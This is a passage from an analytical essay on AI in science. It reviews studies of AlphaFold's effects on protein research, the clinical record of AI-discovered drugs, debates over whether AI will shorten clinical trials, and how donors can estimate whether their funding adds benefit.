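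The total stayed flat partly because only about 13% of the deposited structures lacked a close relative, so AlphaFold removed an obstacle that most projects did not face. It also did not change the earlier steps, such as growing the crystal, which can still fail.

### More research on unsolved proteins

Most biologists never solve a protein structure, but many use them. Hill and Stein studied whether AlphaFold changed what these scientists work on by comparing proteins instead of people. They started with 546,646 proteins from Swiss-Prot, a database in which expert curators link each protein to the important papers about it. The comparison group is the roughly 8% whose structures laboratories had already solved, because a prediction added little for them. The treated group is the other 92%, which went from having no structure of their own to having a good prediction.

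Between 2017 and 2020, curators linked an average of 4.83 papers to each solved protein and 0.55 to each unsolved one. Because the groups started so far apart, Hill and Stein assumed that without AlphaFold their paper counts would have changed by the same percentage, rather than by the same number. The counts had changed by the same percentage in the years before the release. Hill and Stein also left out papers that reported a structure, because they wanted to measure the research that follows from knowing one.

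In the main count, the yearly number of papers in 2022–2024 was about 39% lower than before for solved proteins, and about 29% lower for unsolved ones. The relative effect is

0.71 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 1.16, or a rise of 16%.

The counts probably fell because curators take years to read and link new papers, so recent counts are incomplete. A delay that affects all the proteins equally doesn't bias the comparison. But if curators now get to papers on obscure proteins sooner than they used to, the estimate is too high.

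Research on unsolved proteins rose 22% to 25% relative to research on solved ones when Hill and Stein divided each paper among the proteins it covers, or counted only papers about a single protein. The relative rise grew over time and reached 35% to 40% by 2024. If each paper counts once, unsolved proteins received roughly 45% of the research before the AlphaFold release, and a 22% relative rise would take that to about 50%. The other half still goes to the 8% of proteins that laboratories had solved by 2021.

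One of the papers behind these numbers is about fertilisation. Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs that is needed for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognised sperm. An AlphaFold prediction pointed the team to Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction and no solved structure. They guessed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins together form the part that Bouncer recognises, and confirmed this with experiments.

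Other events could have moved biologists towards obscure proteins around 2021, so Hill and Stein looked for direct evidence of AlphaFold's influence. By 2024 about 2% of protein papers cited one of the three main AlphaFold papers, and the rate was about 50% higher for papers on previously unsolved proteins. That difference is consistent with an AlphaFold effect, but both rates are low. If AlphaFold caused the whole 35% rise, about a quarter of the 2024 papers on previously unsolved proteins exist because of it, yet only a few per cent of the papers on those proteins cite it. Biologists may look up a prediction without mentioning it, as Hill and Stein suspect, or build on another paper that used one. AlphaFold may also have caused only part of the rise.

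Two other checks support the direction of the result. When Hill and Stein counted a protein as solved if any relative with 30% of the same sequence had a structure, the estimate fell to between 7% and 17%. A drop is expected, because this definition moves many proteins that AlphaFold helped into the comparison group. Hill and Stein also compared very short proteins, since Google DeepMind published no predictions for those under 15 amino acids. Research on proteins just long enough to get a prediction rose about 14 times as much as research on the others. That figure is almost useless as a measure of the effect's size, since the interval for 2024 runs from 2 to 200 times, but it points the same way.

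### No visible rise in early drug research

Before a company develops a drug, chemists test whether small molecules stick to the protein they want to affect. Hill and Stein repeated their comparison using ChEMBL, a public database of such tests. They estimated a relative rise of 2% for unsolved proteins, with a 95% confidence interval from about −22% to +34%. The data are consistent with no effect, and also with an effect as large as the one on basic research. Companies keep many of their tests secret, which adds to the uncertainty.

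If the true effect is small, the most likely reason is that knowing a protein's shape is not enough to start a drug project. Chemists also need evidence that the protein matters in a disease, and biologists had barely studied most of these proteins. That evidence may be coming, since by 2024 papers on the role of these proteins in disease had risen by 60% or more relative to papers on proteins with solved structures.

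### Do AlphaFold's users find more?

The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that advises governments on innovation policy, studied AlphaFold's users instead. Google DeepMind supported the work, though the lab says it kept control of the methods and conclusions. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, tracked researchers from the first time they cited AlphaFold, either directly or through a chain of other papers. They matched these researchers with structural biologists who had similar publication histories and compared how the two groups' output changed.

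Individual AlphaFold users deposited about 45% more structures than the comparison group. They deposited 49% more novel structures (the first for a given protein), and laboratories that used AlphaFold deposited 44% more. The odds that a user would find a shape unlike any known one were 53% higher. Paper counts rose by only 2.5% for individuals and about 5% for laboratories.

A 45% gain among AlphaFold users and Hill and Stein's flat total can both be right, because users account for a small share of all structures. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 came with a paper citing AlphaFold. Suppose, then, that users deposited 20 of every 100 structures. If AlphaFold had raised their output by 45%, they would otherwise have deposited about 14, and the total would have been 94. The whole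 field would have grown by only 6% or 7%, which is easy to miss in quarterly counts that Hill and Stein describe as level or slightly higher.

The 45% is probably too high. A structural biologist is most likely to cite AlphaFold while writing up a structure, so the first citation tends to come during a productive period. Renault and colleagues showed how a similar rule for dating adoption inflated estimates for language models. Matching on past publications also doesn't remove differences in funding and ambition.

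Ampudia Vicente and Richardson reply that ambitious scientists would adopt any promising new method, and that users of other recent methods showed little or no gain in structures. The point is fair but limited, because the other AI methods in their comparison attracted mostly computational researchers, who have less reason to deposit experimental structures. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson accept that they cannot establish strict cause and effect without an experiment.

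### Smaller universities

Funders also hope that free tools will help scientists outside the richest institutions. *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) divided 500 universities into four groups that had each produced a quarter of the protein papers in 17 top journals. The top group had 12 universities and the bottom group 364. By 2023 the bottom group's share of structural-biology papers had risen from about 24% to 30%.

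AlphaFold2 can't explain most of that rise, because the share had already reached nearly 29% within two years after the first AlphaFold appeared in 2018, and that system was not accurate enough to replace experiments. The timing fits AlphaFold2 better in other protein research, where the bottom group's share stayed level until AlphaFold2 and then rose from 26% to 30% in two years. Papers on other subjects in the same journals showed no such change. These universities rank between 137th and 500th in the world, so the result provides little evidence about laboratories in poor countries.

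### A long decline that stopped

Sun and colleagues asked whether experimenters chose less familiar proteins after 2021. They examined 245,396 entries in the Protein Data Bank and grouped proteins that share at least 70% of their sequence. They called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one from the same group before the previous year. Because one project can produce many entries, they gave every project the same weight.

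Before AlphaFold's release, the novel share was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, as laboratories kept returning to proteins they already knew. It stopped falling after the release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than if the decline had continued.

Of that 4.4 points, 4.2 come from assuming that the earlier decline of 1.2 points a year would have continued for another three and a half years. Laboratories were not choosing more novel proteins than in 2021, so the size of AlphaFold's effect depends on whether the decline would have continued without it. Sun and colleagues have some evidence that AlphaFold was responsible. The decline stopped mainly for proteins with a confidence score of at least 70, and continued where the predictions were poor. Papers citing AlphaFold also studied 38% more novel proteins than other papers of the same period, but this evidence is weaker because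 scientists with an unfamiliar protein have the most reason to consult AlphaFold. Other AI models of proteins, which appeared at about the same time, and the reopening of laboratories after the pandemic could also help explain the change.

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern among scientists who use structures without solving them. They used a language model to identify 248,191 papers that drew on structural knowledge. The share of these papers about genes without an experimental structure had been falling until 2021, but by 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend. As a check, they compared these papers with gene papers that did not use structures and got a similar estimate of 5.2 points. In that comparison group, the share kept falling.

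Some of the attention went to human genes that scientists had neglected. An earlier study had used each gene's properties to predict how much research it should attract, and marked 6,981 of about 15,000 genes as possibly understudied. By 2025, the share of papers using protein structures that covered one of these genes was 3.2 percentage points above trend, a 29% gain relative to the 2020 level. This is good evidence for donors who hope AI will help neglected areas, although it concerns genes rather than the diseases of poor countries.

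### Why the new structures looked worse

Crystallographers can set aside some of their X-ray data and later check the finished structure against it. The mismatch is called R-free, and lower is better. Structures in papers citing AlphaFold had worse R-free values than others, which might suggest that AI had made scientists careless.

Sun and colleagues then looked at resolution, which measures the finest detail the X-ray data can show. Resolution depends mostly on the crystal and the imaging, so AlphaFold can hardly affect it. The structures in papers citing AlphaFold also had worse resolution. When they compared structures with the same resolution, the difference in R-free disappeared.

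An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a careful laboratory gets an R-free of 0.18 from good crystals and 0.24 from poor ones, with or without AI. If 70% of AlphaFold users' projects have poor crystals, their average is

0.7 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.222.

If only 30% of the other projects do, their average is 0.198. The users look worse even though they do equally good work on any given crystal. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also found that more novel structures tended to have worse resolution, and thought the likely reason was that the proteins were harder.

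A foundation that judged grantees by average quality would therefore mark down the laboratories that took on the hardest proteins. It would do better to compare projects of similar difficulty, or to ask whether anyone had solved the protein's structure before.

### Where the tool helps most

Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI cover slightly less ground than other papers, while the AlphaFold studies found research spreading outwards. Sun and colleagues offer an explanation in the form of a small model. A scientist can take on only one project. Let z be the project's distance from existing knowledge, so that a protein with no solved relatives has a high z. The effect of an AI tool at that distance is

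r(z) = h_post(z) ÷ h_pre(z),

where h_post(z) is the chance of success with AI and h_pre(z) is the chance without it. If r rises with z, the tool helps most with unfamiliar projects and draws scientists towards them. If r falls with z, it helps most with familiar projects and draws scientists back.

Suppose that success with a familiar protein is worth 10 points, success with an obscure one is worth 50, and either project uses 2 points' worth of resources. Without AI, the chances of success are 50% and 10%. The expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 for the familiar protein and 0.1 × 50 − 2 = 3 for the obscure one, so a scientist has no reason to prefer either. The table adds two imaginary tools.

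| | Familiar protein | Obscure protein | Scientist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% chance, worth 3 | 10% chance, worth 3 | Either |
| Tool A (r = 1.2, then 2) | 60% chance, worth 4 | 20% chance, worth 8 | Obscure |
| Tool B (r = 1.6, then 1.1) | 80% chance, worth 6 | 11% chance, worth 3.5 | Familiar |

Tool B makes the obscure project slightly more attractive, but the scientist still abandons it because the familiar project has improved much more. Tool A has limits too. If a protein is so strange that the chance of success is 1%, doubling that chance to 2% still leaves the project worth 0.02 × 50 − 2 = −1, so nobody will attempt it.

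AlphaFold looks like Tool A. Its average confidence score in Hill and Stein's data is 87.5 for unsolved proteins and 87.8 for solved ones, so its predictions are about equally good for both. Scientists knew far less about the shapes of the unsolved proteins before 2021, so AlphaFold added the most there. It can predict these shapes because it learned general regularities in how proteins fold. It works nearly as well when its developers take away all similar structures.

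Before AlphaFold, molecular replacement was more like Tool B, because it required a related protein whose structure was already solved, which rewarded scientists for staying close to what others had done. AlphaFold changed that. In Hill and Stein's figures, use of the technique rose about 1.4-fold for proteins with no similar structure and less than 1.1-fold for those with very close relatives. These figures measure how often the technique was used, not how often it succeeded, but they are the closest thing to a measurement of r.

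Many of the AI papers that Hao and colleagues studied probably used tools that need a lot of data from their users, since the papers clustered in topics with plenty of data. With AlphaFold, a biologist studying an obscure protein needed only its sequence, because Google DeepMind had already trained the model and published the predicted structure.

Sun and colleagues built the model after they had seen their results, and it covers only two cases, AlphaFold and molecular replacement. It gives a plausible account of both but predicted neither. A funder could test it on new tools. A blind contest such as OpenADMET's could score each entry separately on molecules close to the training data and on molecules far from it, and compare both scores with those of the best older method. An average score would hide the difference, because an entry can come first by doing even better on molecules close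 to the training data.

### When weak AI makes scientists more cautious

Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, reaches a related conclusion from different assumptions. In this model, every possible question is a point on a line, and neighbouring questions have similar answers. AI can fill gaps between known points if they are not too wide. If researchers know what a drug does at 10 milligrams and at 50, AI can work out its effect at 30 but not at 100. Scientists earn more credit when their discoveries help other people make better decisions, and a discovery is more useful if AI can connect it to what people already know.

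Suppose a scientist without AI would choose a question six steps from the nearest known answer. If AI can bridge only one step, the scientist still goes six. If AI can bridge four steps, the scientist may pull back to four, because a discovery there comes with reliable answers to everything in between. Gans calls this "working to the AI". If AI can bridge ten steps, the scientist goes to ten. Gans does not regard pulling back to four as a loss, since the scientist is making good use of the tool.

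This explanation concerns AI used by the people who use the research. Gans expects AI used by scientists themselves to keep them closer to familiar subjects, because it makes research easier in areas they already know well. AlphaFold fits that prediction badly, since scientists used it themselves and some moved into less familiar areas. Gans describes AlphaFold as filling in between known structures, whereas Sun and colleagues stress how well it works far from them. The theory's prediction depends largely on how far from known structures AlphaFold can work. The best evidence so far that it can work far from them is that its confidence scores barely differ between solved and unsolved proteins. Nobody has an independent measure of this range for most other AI tools, so the theory can explain either a narrowing or a widening of research after the fact.

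Wider research isn't always better, either. *Growth in AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) finds that AI able to bridge wide gaps in knowledge can slow economic growth, because scattered discoveries give later researchers less to build on. AI that can bridge only narrower gaps encourages scientists to fill in the detail, which raises growth if ideas are getting harder to find. Protein science has a mild version of this problem. Biologists now have predicted shapes for thousands of human proteins whose function they hardly understand, and drug researchers have not yet found much use for them.

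Competition can also reverse AI's effect on ambitious research. In the model in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a firm profits from an invention until a rival replaces it. A little AI makes it easier to combine distant ideas, so firms attempt more of these ambitious combinations. A lot of AI also helps rivals replace inventions sooner, and beyond some point firms go back to small, quick improvements. This matters less to an academic biologist studying an obscure protein than to a drug company, which needs years of sales to pay for its trials.

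## Will faster discovery bring faster cures?

Most of these donors care more about treatments than about discoveries. A new medicine usually spends more years in tests on people than in the laboratory, and companies abandon most medicines during those tests. Researchers have so far used AI mostly in the laboratory.

### From target to approval

Drug discovery usually starts with a target, a protein that scientists think drives a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it over many rounds, and test it in cells and animals. Insilico Medicine, a drug company built around AI, says this early work usually takes two and a half to four years. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that its own programmes take 12 to 18 months on average, and its chemists make and test only 60 to 200 molecules for each.

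Trials in people come next. A phase 1 trial looks for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people. A phase 2 trial gives the drug to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and a phase 3 trial compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 people. The company then sends the results to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

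*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) uses 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023 to calculate how often drugs pass each stage. A drug that a company tested against two diseases counts as two programmes. The table applies these rates to 1,000 drugs entering phase 1. The trial lengths are the FDA's, as quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

| Stage | Usual length | Share that pass | Left from 1,000 | Where AI might help |
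|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Several months | 47% | 473 | Designing molecules that the body tolerates |
| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | 28% | 132 | Choosing the right target |
| Phase 3 | 1 to 4 years | 55% | 73 | Finding patients and hospitals |
| Regulator's review | About 10 months | 92% | 67 | Drafting the application |

The overall success rate of 6.7% is down from 10.4% in the 2014 edition of the same analysis and 7.9% in the 2021 edition. Chancellor gives several reasons for the fall. Companies have already developed the easier drugs, and more of them now work on cancer, where only 4.7% of drugs succeed. They also stop more programmes in phase 1, because many phase 1 trials now include patients and look for early signs of benefit.

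The whole process takes longer than the trials, because companies need time between trials to analyse results, raise money and sign up hospitals. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) gives a median of 8.3 years for clinical development. The industry association BIO (2021) gives an average of 10.5 years from phase 1 to approval, though a few very slow programmes can pull an average well above the median. The average time in trials also rose, from 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 months in 2014–2018.

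Estimates of cost vary even more. OpenAI uses a figure of about $2.6 billion per approved drug. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites $671 million for the three trial phases of a cancer drug. The cancer figure includes the cost of failed drugs but not the laboratory work.

AI could therefore help patients in two ways, by reducing the number of drugs that fail or by getting each drug to patients sooner. If better targets doubled the pass rate in phase 2, about 134 of the 1,000 drugs would win approval instead of 67, and each approved drug would cost roughly half as much to develop, but the trials would take just as long.

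### The record so far

Jayatunga and colleagues made the best-known count of AI-discovered drugs by searching the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI. They found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 compounds that had finished phase 1 by the end of 2023 had succeeded (about 87%), but only 4 of the 10 that had finished phase 2 had done so.

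Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 68% to 97% for phase 1 and from about 12% to 74% for phase 2. The phase 1 rate is clearly above the industry's 47%, but the phase 2 result is compatible with AI drugs succeeding much less often than other drugs or more than twice as often.

A phase 1 trial mostly tests the molecule, while phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026) concludes that AI is good at designing molecules with drug-like properties but does not yet reduce the uncertainty about the biology. The cancer review also reports that Bender and colleagues give AI less credit, because most AI programmes pursue familiar targets with familiar chemistry, where safety problems are rarer anyway.

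The comparison may also overstate AI companies' success, since passing phase 1 often means only that the company moved the drug to phase 2. A large company with dozens of drugs can drop one at the first weak result, but a start-up with a single drug has a strong incentive to continue. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that the companies supplied much of the data and use "AI-discovered" for anything from one AI-assisted step to an entirely AI-driven process.

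Several well-known candidates have already failed or been dropped. Exscientia took under 12 months to design DSP-1181, the first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that its developers dropped it after phase 1 although it appeared safe. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Recursion's REC-994 showed limited benefit, that Exscientia ended a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested the approach was weak, and that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug disappointed. These cases show that a company can save years in the laboratory and still end up with no medicine, but they don't show that AI makes worse drugs, because ordinary drugs fail in the same ways.

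### Rentosertib

Insilico's rentosertib is the most informative case, because AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and typically kills patients within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it. Insilico's software combined data from scarred tissue with the scientific literature and ranked a protein called TNIK as a promising target. A second system generated molecules to block TNIK.

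Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, reported a phase 2a trial with 71 patients at 22 sites in China. They randomly assigned patients to one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. At least one adverse event occurred in 71% of the placebo group, compared with 72% to 83% of the groups on the drug. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

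The encouraging result, a secondary one, was that patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 less. Both averages are uncertain because one group had only 18 patients and the other 17. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals puts the difference at 119 millilitres, with a range from about −10 to 250, which narrowly includes zero. The investigators also tested three doses and measured several outcomes, making it more likely that one good result would arise by chance. Quality-of-life data were "largely inconclusive", according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

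Insilico has started a phase 3 trial and plans to compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September, 15 months after the phase 2a results appeared in *Nature Medicine*. The company says it needs about that long to find a new drug candidate. Even if all 320 patients had started on the same day, the last dose would not come until September 2027.

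### The first approval may come in March

The FDA had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a daily psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. Campbell (2026) reports in *EADV 2026* that the pill completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients by week 16 of a phase 3 trial, compared with 13.9% for an existing drug, deucravacitinib. The FDA expects to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

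People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, used physics-based simulations together with machine learning. The drug also acts on the same protein as deucravacitinib, which has been on sale since 2022. An approval would be good evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target, but little evidence that AI can find new ways to treat a disease.

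It is also relatively easy to prove that a psoriasis drug works, because doctors can see the skin clear within weeks. Of the skin drugs that enter phase 1, 17% win approval, compared with 5.3% of neurological drugs and 4.5% of respiratory drugs, such as rentosertib.

### Would better drugs make trials shorter?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks so. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that as AI designs better drugs, clinical trials will speed up and might take one year. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the reasoning, which is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. If a drug has a small effect, researchers need a great many patients to tell the effect from chance. A common rule of thumb is

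patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²,

where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the normal spread between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients in each group. A drug four times as effective needs only 25, and a company can recruit 50 patients much faster than 800. A company that is confident in a drug could also prepare phase 3 while phase 2 is still running. Covid vaccine makers overlapped their trials in this way and had a vaccine in use within a year.

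Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, replies that Amodei has confused the chance that a trial succeeds with the time it takes. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, she lists the steps that stay slow however good the drug is. Companies must recruit patients at many hospitals, satisfy unclear regulations, and wait for the disease to get worse in the comparison group.

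Her best example is osteoporosis. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 84% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development, which suggests that better predictions are not enough to draw companies into the field. Fractures are rare and unpredictable, so a phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

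The cost of trials may not be the whole explanation. Cheap generic drugs already prevent many fractures, so a new drug would add less benefit and earn less money. But Teslo also cites a 2015 study of cancer research that links slow trials to lower investment. Regulators accept quick measures of success for most blood cancers but for only about half of solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. If AI produces better drugs but trials stay slow, Teslo expects companies to favour diseases where trials give quick results and neglect conditions such as ageing.

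Both are partly right. Suppose a company is testing a bone drug, and 2% of untreated patients break a hip within three years. The trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group to show that the drug halves that risk, but just under 400 if the drug prevents every fracture. A perfect drug would therefore cut the size of the trial by five-sixths, as Amodei's argument implies. The trial would still last three years unless the company enrolled more people to see enough fractures sooner. Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine prevented about 95% of cases, and its trial still enrolled more than 43,000 people. The trial finished in months because the disease was spreading so fast that 170 participants fell ill.

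Safety testing also requires a minimum number of patients. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that harms one patient in 1,000, a company must give the drug to about 3,000 people. Takeda tested zasocitinib in nearly that many. Rarer side effects require more patients, and a more effective drug doesn't reduce the number, though regulators accept smaller trials for deadly diseases with no good treatment.

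Teslo also objects that AI cannot yet design such excellent drugs, because developers train it mainly on data from cells and animals. To predict what happens in patients, it needs detailed patient data, which come from trials. If she is right, developers will have to run many more small trials before AI can design drugs with effects large enough to shorten trials.

Amodei most recently forecast that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years of September 2026. At the median pace, a drug would have to enter human trials by about the middle of 2028 to win approval by September 2036, the end of that period. If trials took only a year, as Amodei predicts, scientists could discover the drug as late as 2035.

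### The case of Alzheimer's

In 2025, Jacob Trefethen, who now directs the OpenAI Foundation's life-science grants, published two essays, *AI will not suddenly lead to an Alzheimer's cure* and *AI could help lead to an Alzheimer's cure*. In the podcast episode *Will AI solve medicine?*, he and Dattani discuss medicine more broadly, including where AI could speed up each step of drug development and where biology, data and economics would still limit it.

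The argument against a sudden cure is especially strong for a disease with so many possible causes. Scientists can rarely examine living patients' brain tissue, so much of the missing information isn't in any paper or database an AI system could read.

Even a perfect molecule would take years to reach patients. Suppose it were ready in January 2027 and its developer skipped phase 2. A year of safety testing, a year of recruitment, 18 months of treatment, six months to analyse the results and apply, and a ten-month review would bring approval in late 2031, nearly five years later. That would still be much faster than usual.

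AI could help by raising the odds that a drug succeeds. At the average success rate for neurological drugs, ten independent candidates entering phase 1 have a 42% chance of producing at least one approval. If AI doubled each drug's chance, that would rise to 67%. The odds are lower for Alzheimer's, given its record of failed drugs, but improving each drug's chance would still raise them. The two titles are compatible because AI can make a treatment by 2040 more likely even if one by 2030 remains unlikely.

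AI might also find a biomarker that shows early whether a drug is working, but it would be hard to know whether to trust that biomarker. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Its two main trials had given conflicting results on whether it slowed the disease, and its maker discontinued it in 2024.

### What would settle the dispute

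Amodei and Teslo make different predictions about AI-designed drugs. If Amodei is right, these drugs will have much larger effects than others, and their phase 3 trials will be smaller and shorter. If Teslo is right, the drugs may succeed more often, but those for slow diseases will still take about as long to reach patients. Rentosertib is only one drug, which is too little evidence to show who is right.

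A count of phase 2 results would at least show whether AI chooses better targets, but Jayatunga and colleagues had only ten finished programmes to count. If 40% of AI drugs truly pass phase 2, compared with 28% of all drugs, researchers would need about 115 finished programmes to detect the difference reliably.

For patients, the simplest measure is the number of new drugs. The FDA has approved around 50 a year throughout the recent advances in AI (Perrigo 2026, *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma*). Most AI-designed drugs entered trials too recently to have changed that number, so a flat count in 2026 is weak evidence against Amodei, though it would be much stronger evidence if it lasted into the mid-2030s. Earlier tools give some reason for caution, because the productivity of drug research kept falling even while DNA sequencing improved a billion-fold.

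### AI inside the trials

AI can also speed up clinical trials, whether or not it helped design the drug. Companies use it to search medical records for eligible patients, choose hospitals, draft documents for regulators, and watch for safety problems. It can help measure results too. In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for drug development, AIM-NASH, which helps assess liver disease in trials.

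There is little evidence on how much time such tools save. OpenAI cites an estimate, which it links to the consultancy McKinsey, that they could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20%, which would cut about 1.7 years from the median of 8.3 years. The estimate is a projection, not a comparison of trials run with and without the tools.

Formation Bio, a company that buys promising drugs and runs the trials itself, claims to save as much as 50% of a trial's time. It speeds up recruitment, regulatory filings and analysis but not treatment, so the 50% figure can't apply to every trial. To halve a three-year trial that includes one year of treatment, the company must cut the other two years to six months. If treatment instead lasts four years, the same 18-month saving shortens the six-year trial by only a quarter. Formation Bio has sold one drug to Sanofi in a deal worth €545 million, which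 shows that the business can make money but not that its trials are faster.

Teslo accepts that these uses help a little. But she doubts they will shorten trials much without regulatory reform, since a company that finds patients in a week must still wait for ethics boards and contracts. The FDA's record supports her view. The agency cut its average review from 26.6 months to 9.9 after 1992, when a new law let it charge companies fees and hire more staff. That saved nearly 17 months without any new technology, almost as much as McKinsey estimates AI could save.

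### What donors could pay for

Donors can't simply pay for the missing trials, because a single large osteoporosis trial would cost between half and all of Biohub's annual budget. But they can pay for things that make other people's trials faster or more likely to succeed, which would also make AI more useful.

Data from patients are the most direct complement to AI. OpenADMET's contests deal mainly with how the body handles a molecule, and AI-designed drugs already seem to do well at that. The larger gap is in phase 2, where most drugs fail. The files on abandoned drugs that CTD Commons hopes to publish could help there, as could more measurements in small early trials. In the rentosertib trial, for example, researchers tracked proteins in patients' blood to see whether the drug was acting on TNIK as intended. A donor could pay for similar tests in other companies' trials on condition that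 the results become public, which would cost far less than running new trials.

Trial capacity includes nurses, beds, laboratories, and hospitals that know how to run a study. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of Capable's six components designs drugs, and much of the speed came from an in-house animal facility, pre-approved protocols and veterinarians on standby. A network of hospitals with standing contracts and staff ready to enrol patients might speed up human trials in a similar way, though human volunteers need more protection and more time to decide whether to take part.

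Regulatory work is probably the cheapest of these complements, and few others have much reason to pay for it. Teslo uses Australia as a model. Most early trials there can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. In the United States, a company must usually also apply to the FDA before its first trial. Industry leaders told Teslo that Australian sites start treating patients about twice as fast, a promising but informal estimate. A donor could pay researchers to compare start times and injuries in the two countries, since reformers will need both numbers to persuade Congress.

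Donors could also help regulators accept quicker measures of success, known as surrogate endpoints. Proof that a surrogate is reliable is a public good because every company can use it. Researchers spent 12 years trying to qualify bone density as a substitute for counting fractures. Teslo blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque process, not a lack of scientific ability. The OpenAI Foundation is already paying the University of California, San Francisco to look for markers of Alzheimer's that could serve as surrogates. If scientists found a good one in 2028 and it took as long to qualify as bone density, trials could not rely on it until 2040. The foundation could shorten that wait by paying now for companies to pool their old trial data, so that the evidence regulators need is ready when a marker is found.

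## Would the work happen without philanthropy, and who sets its direction?

Paying companies to pool old trial data is worthwhile only if patients gain something they would not have had anyway. A simple formula combines the four things a donor needs to estimate:

benefit = chance of success × years brought forward × yearly benefit × additionality.

Suppose a foundation is considering a $10 million grant towards a new treatment. The project has a 10% chance of success, and success would bring the treatment to patients two years sooner. The treatment would then give patients 50,000 healthy life-years every year, a healthy life-year being one year of life in full health. The foundation suspects that others would have paid for most of the same work, so it puts additionality at 30%. The expected benefit is

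0.10 × 2 × 50,000 × 0.30 = 3,000 healthy life-years,

or about $3,300 each. If additionality is really 3%, the grant buys only 300 healthy life-years, at about $33,000 each. Health services in rich countries commonly pay tens of thousands of dollars for a healthy life-year, so $3,300 is a bargain and $33,000 is an ordinary price.

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the answer, so most of the uncertainty comes from the number the foundation knows least about. Health statistics show roughly how much harm a disease does, and past trials give some idea of a drug's chances. If the chance of success in the example is between 5% and 20%, a healthy life-year costs between about $1,700 and $6,700. If additionality is between 3% and 90%, it could cost anywhere from $1,100 to $33,000.

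A project that is less likely to succeed can therefore be the better one to fund. A fashionable project with a 20% chance of success and 10% additionality has a 2% chance of achieving something that would not have happened anyway. An unfashionable project with a 5% chance of success and 90% additionality has a 4.5% chance.

### How much would happen anyway?

Funders mostly point to incentives when they argue that the work would not happen without philanthropy, as Mahajan and Trefethen do for open datasets. This is a sound reason to expect that much of the funded work would not happen otherwise, but no published study seems to have measured this for grants in AI for science.

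The Issues in Science and Technology article on science philanthropy concludes that gifts work best alongside strong public funding. It draws on more than 30 interviews with leaders in government, universities and philanthropy, as well as earlier research and its authors' own experience. The interviewees know the system well, but they also give or receive the money.

Success stories have a similar weakness, because they don't show what would have happened without the funding. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey started with an $8 million gift, and public and private funders have since supported it for more than 25 years. Without the gift, the astronomers might have found the money elsewhere a few years later. Chou and Brammer, writing for Renaissance Philanthropy, report that ARPA-E, a US energy research agency, invested about $2.9 billion in risky projects that later attracted more than $7.6 billion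 from private investors. Some of those projects would probably have attracted investors without the agency's money.

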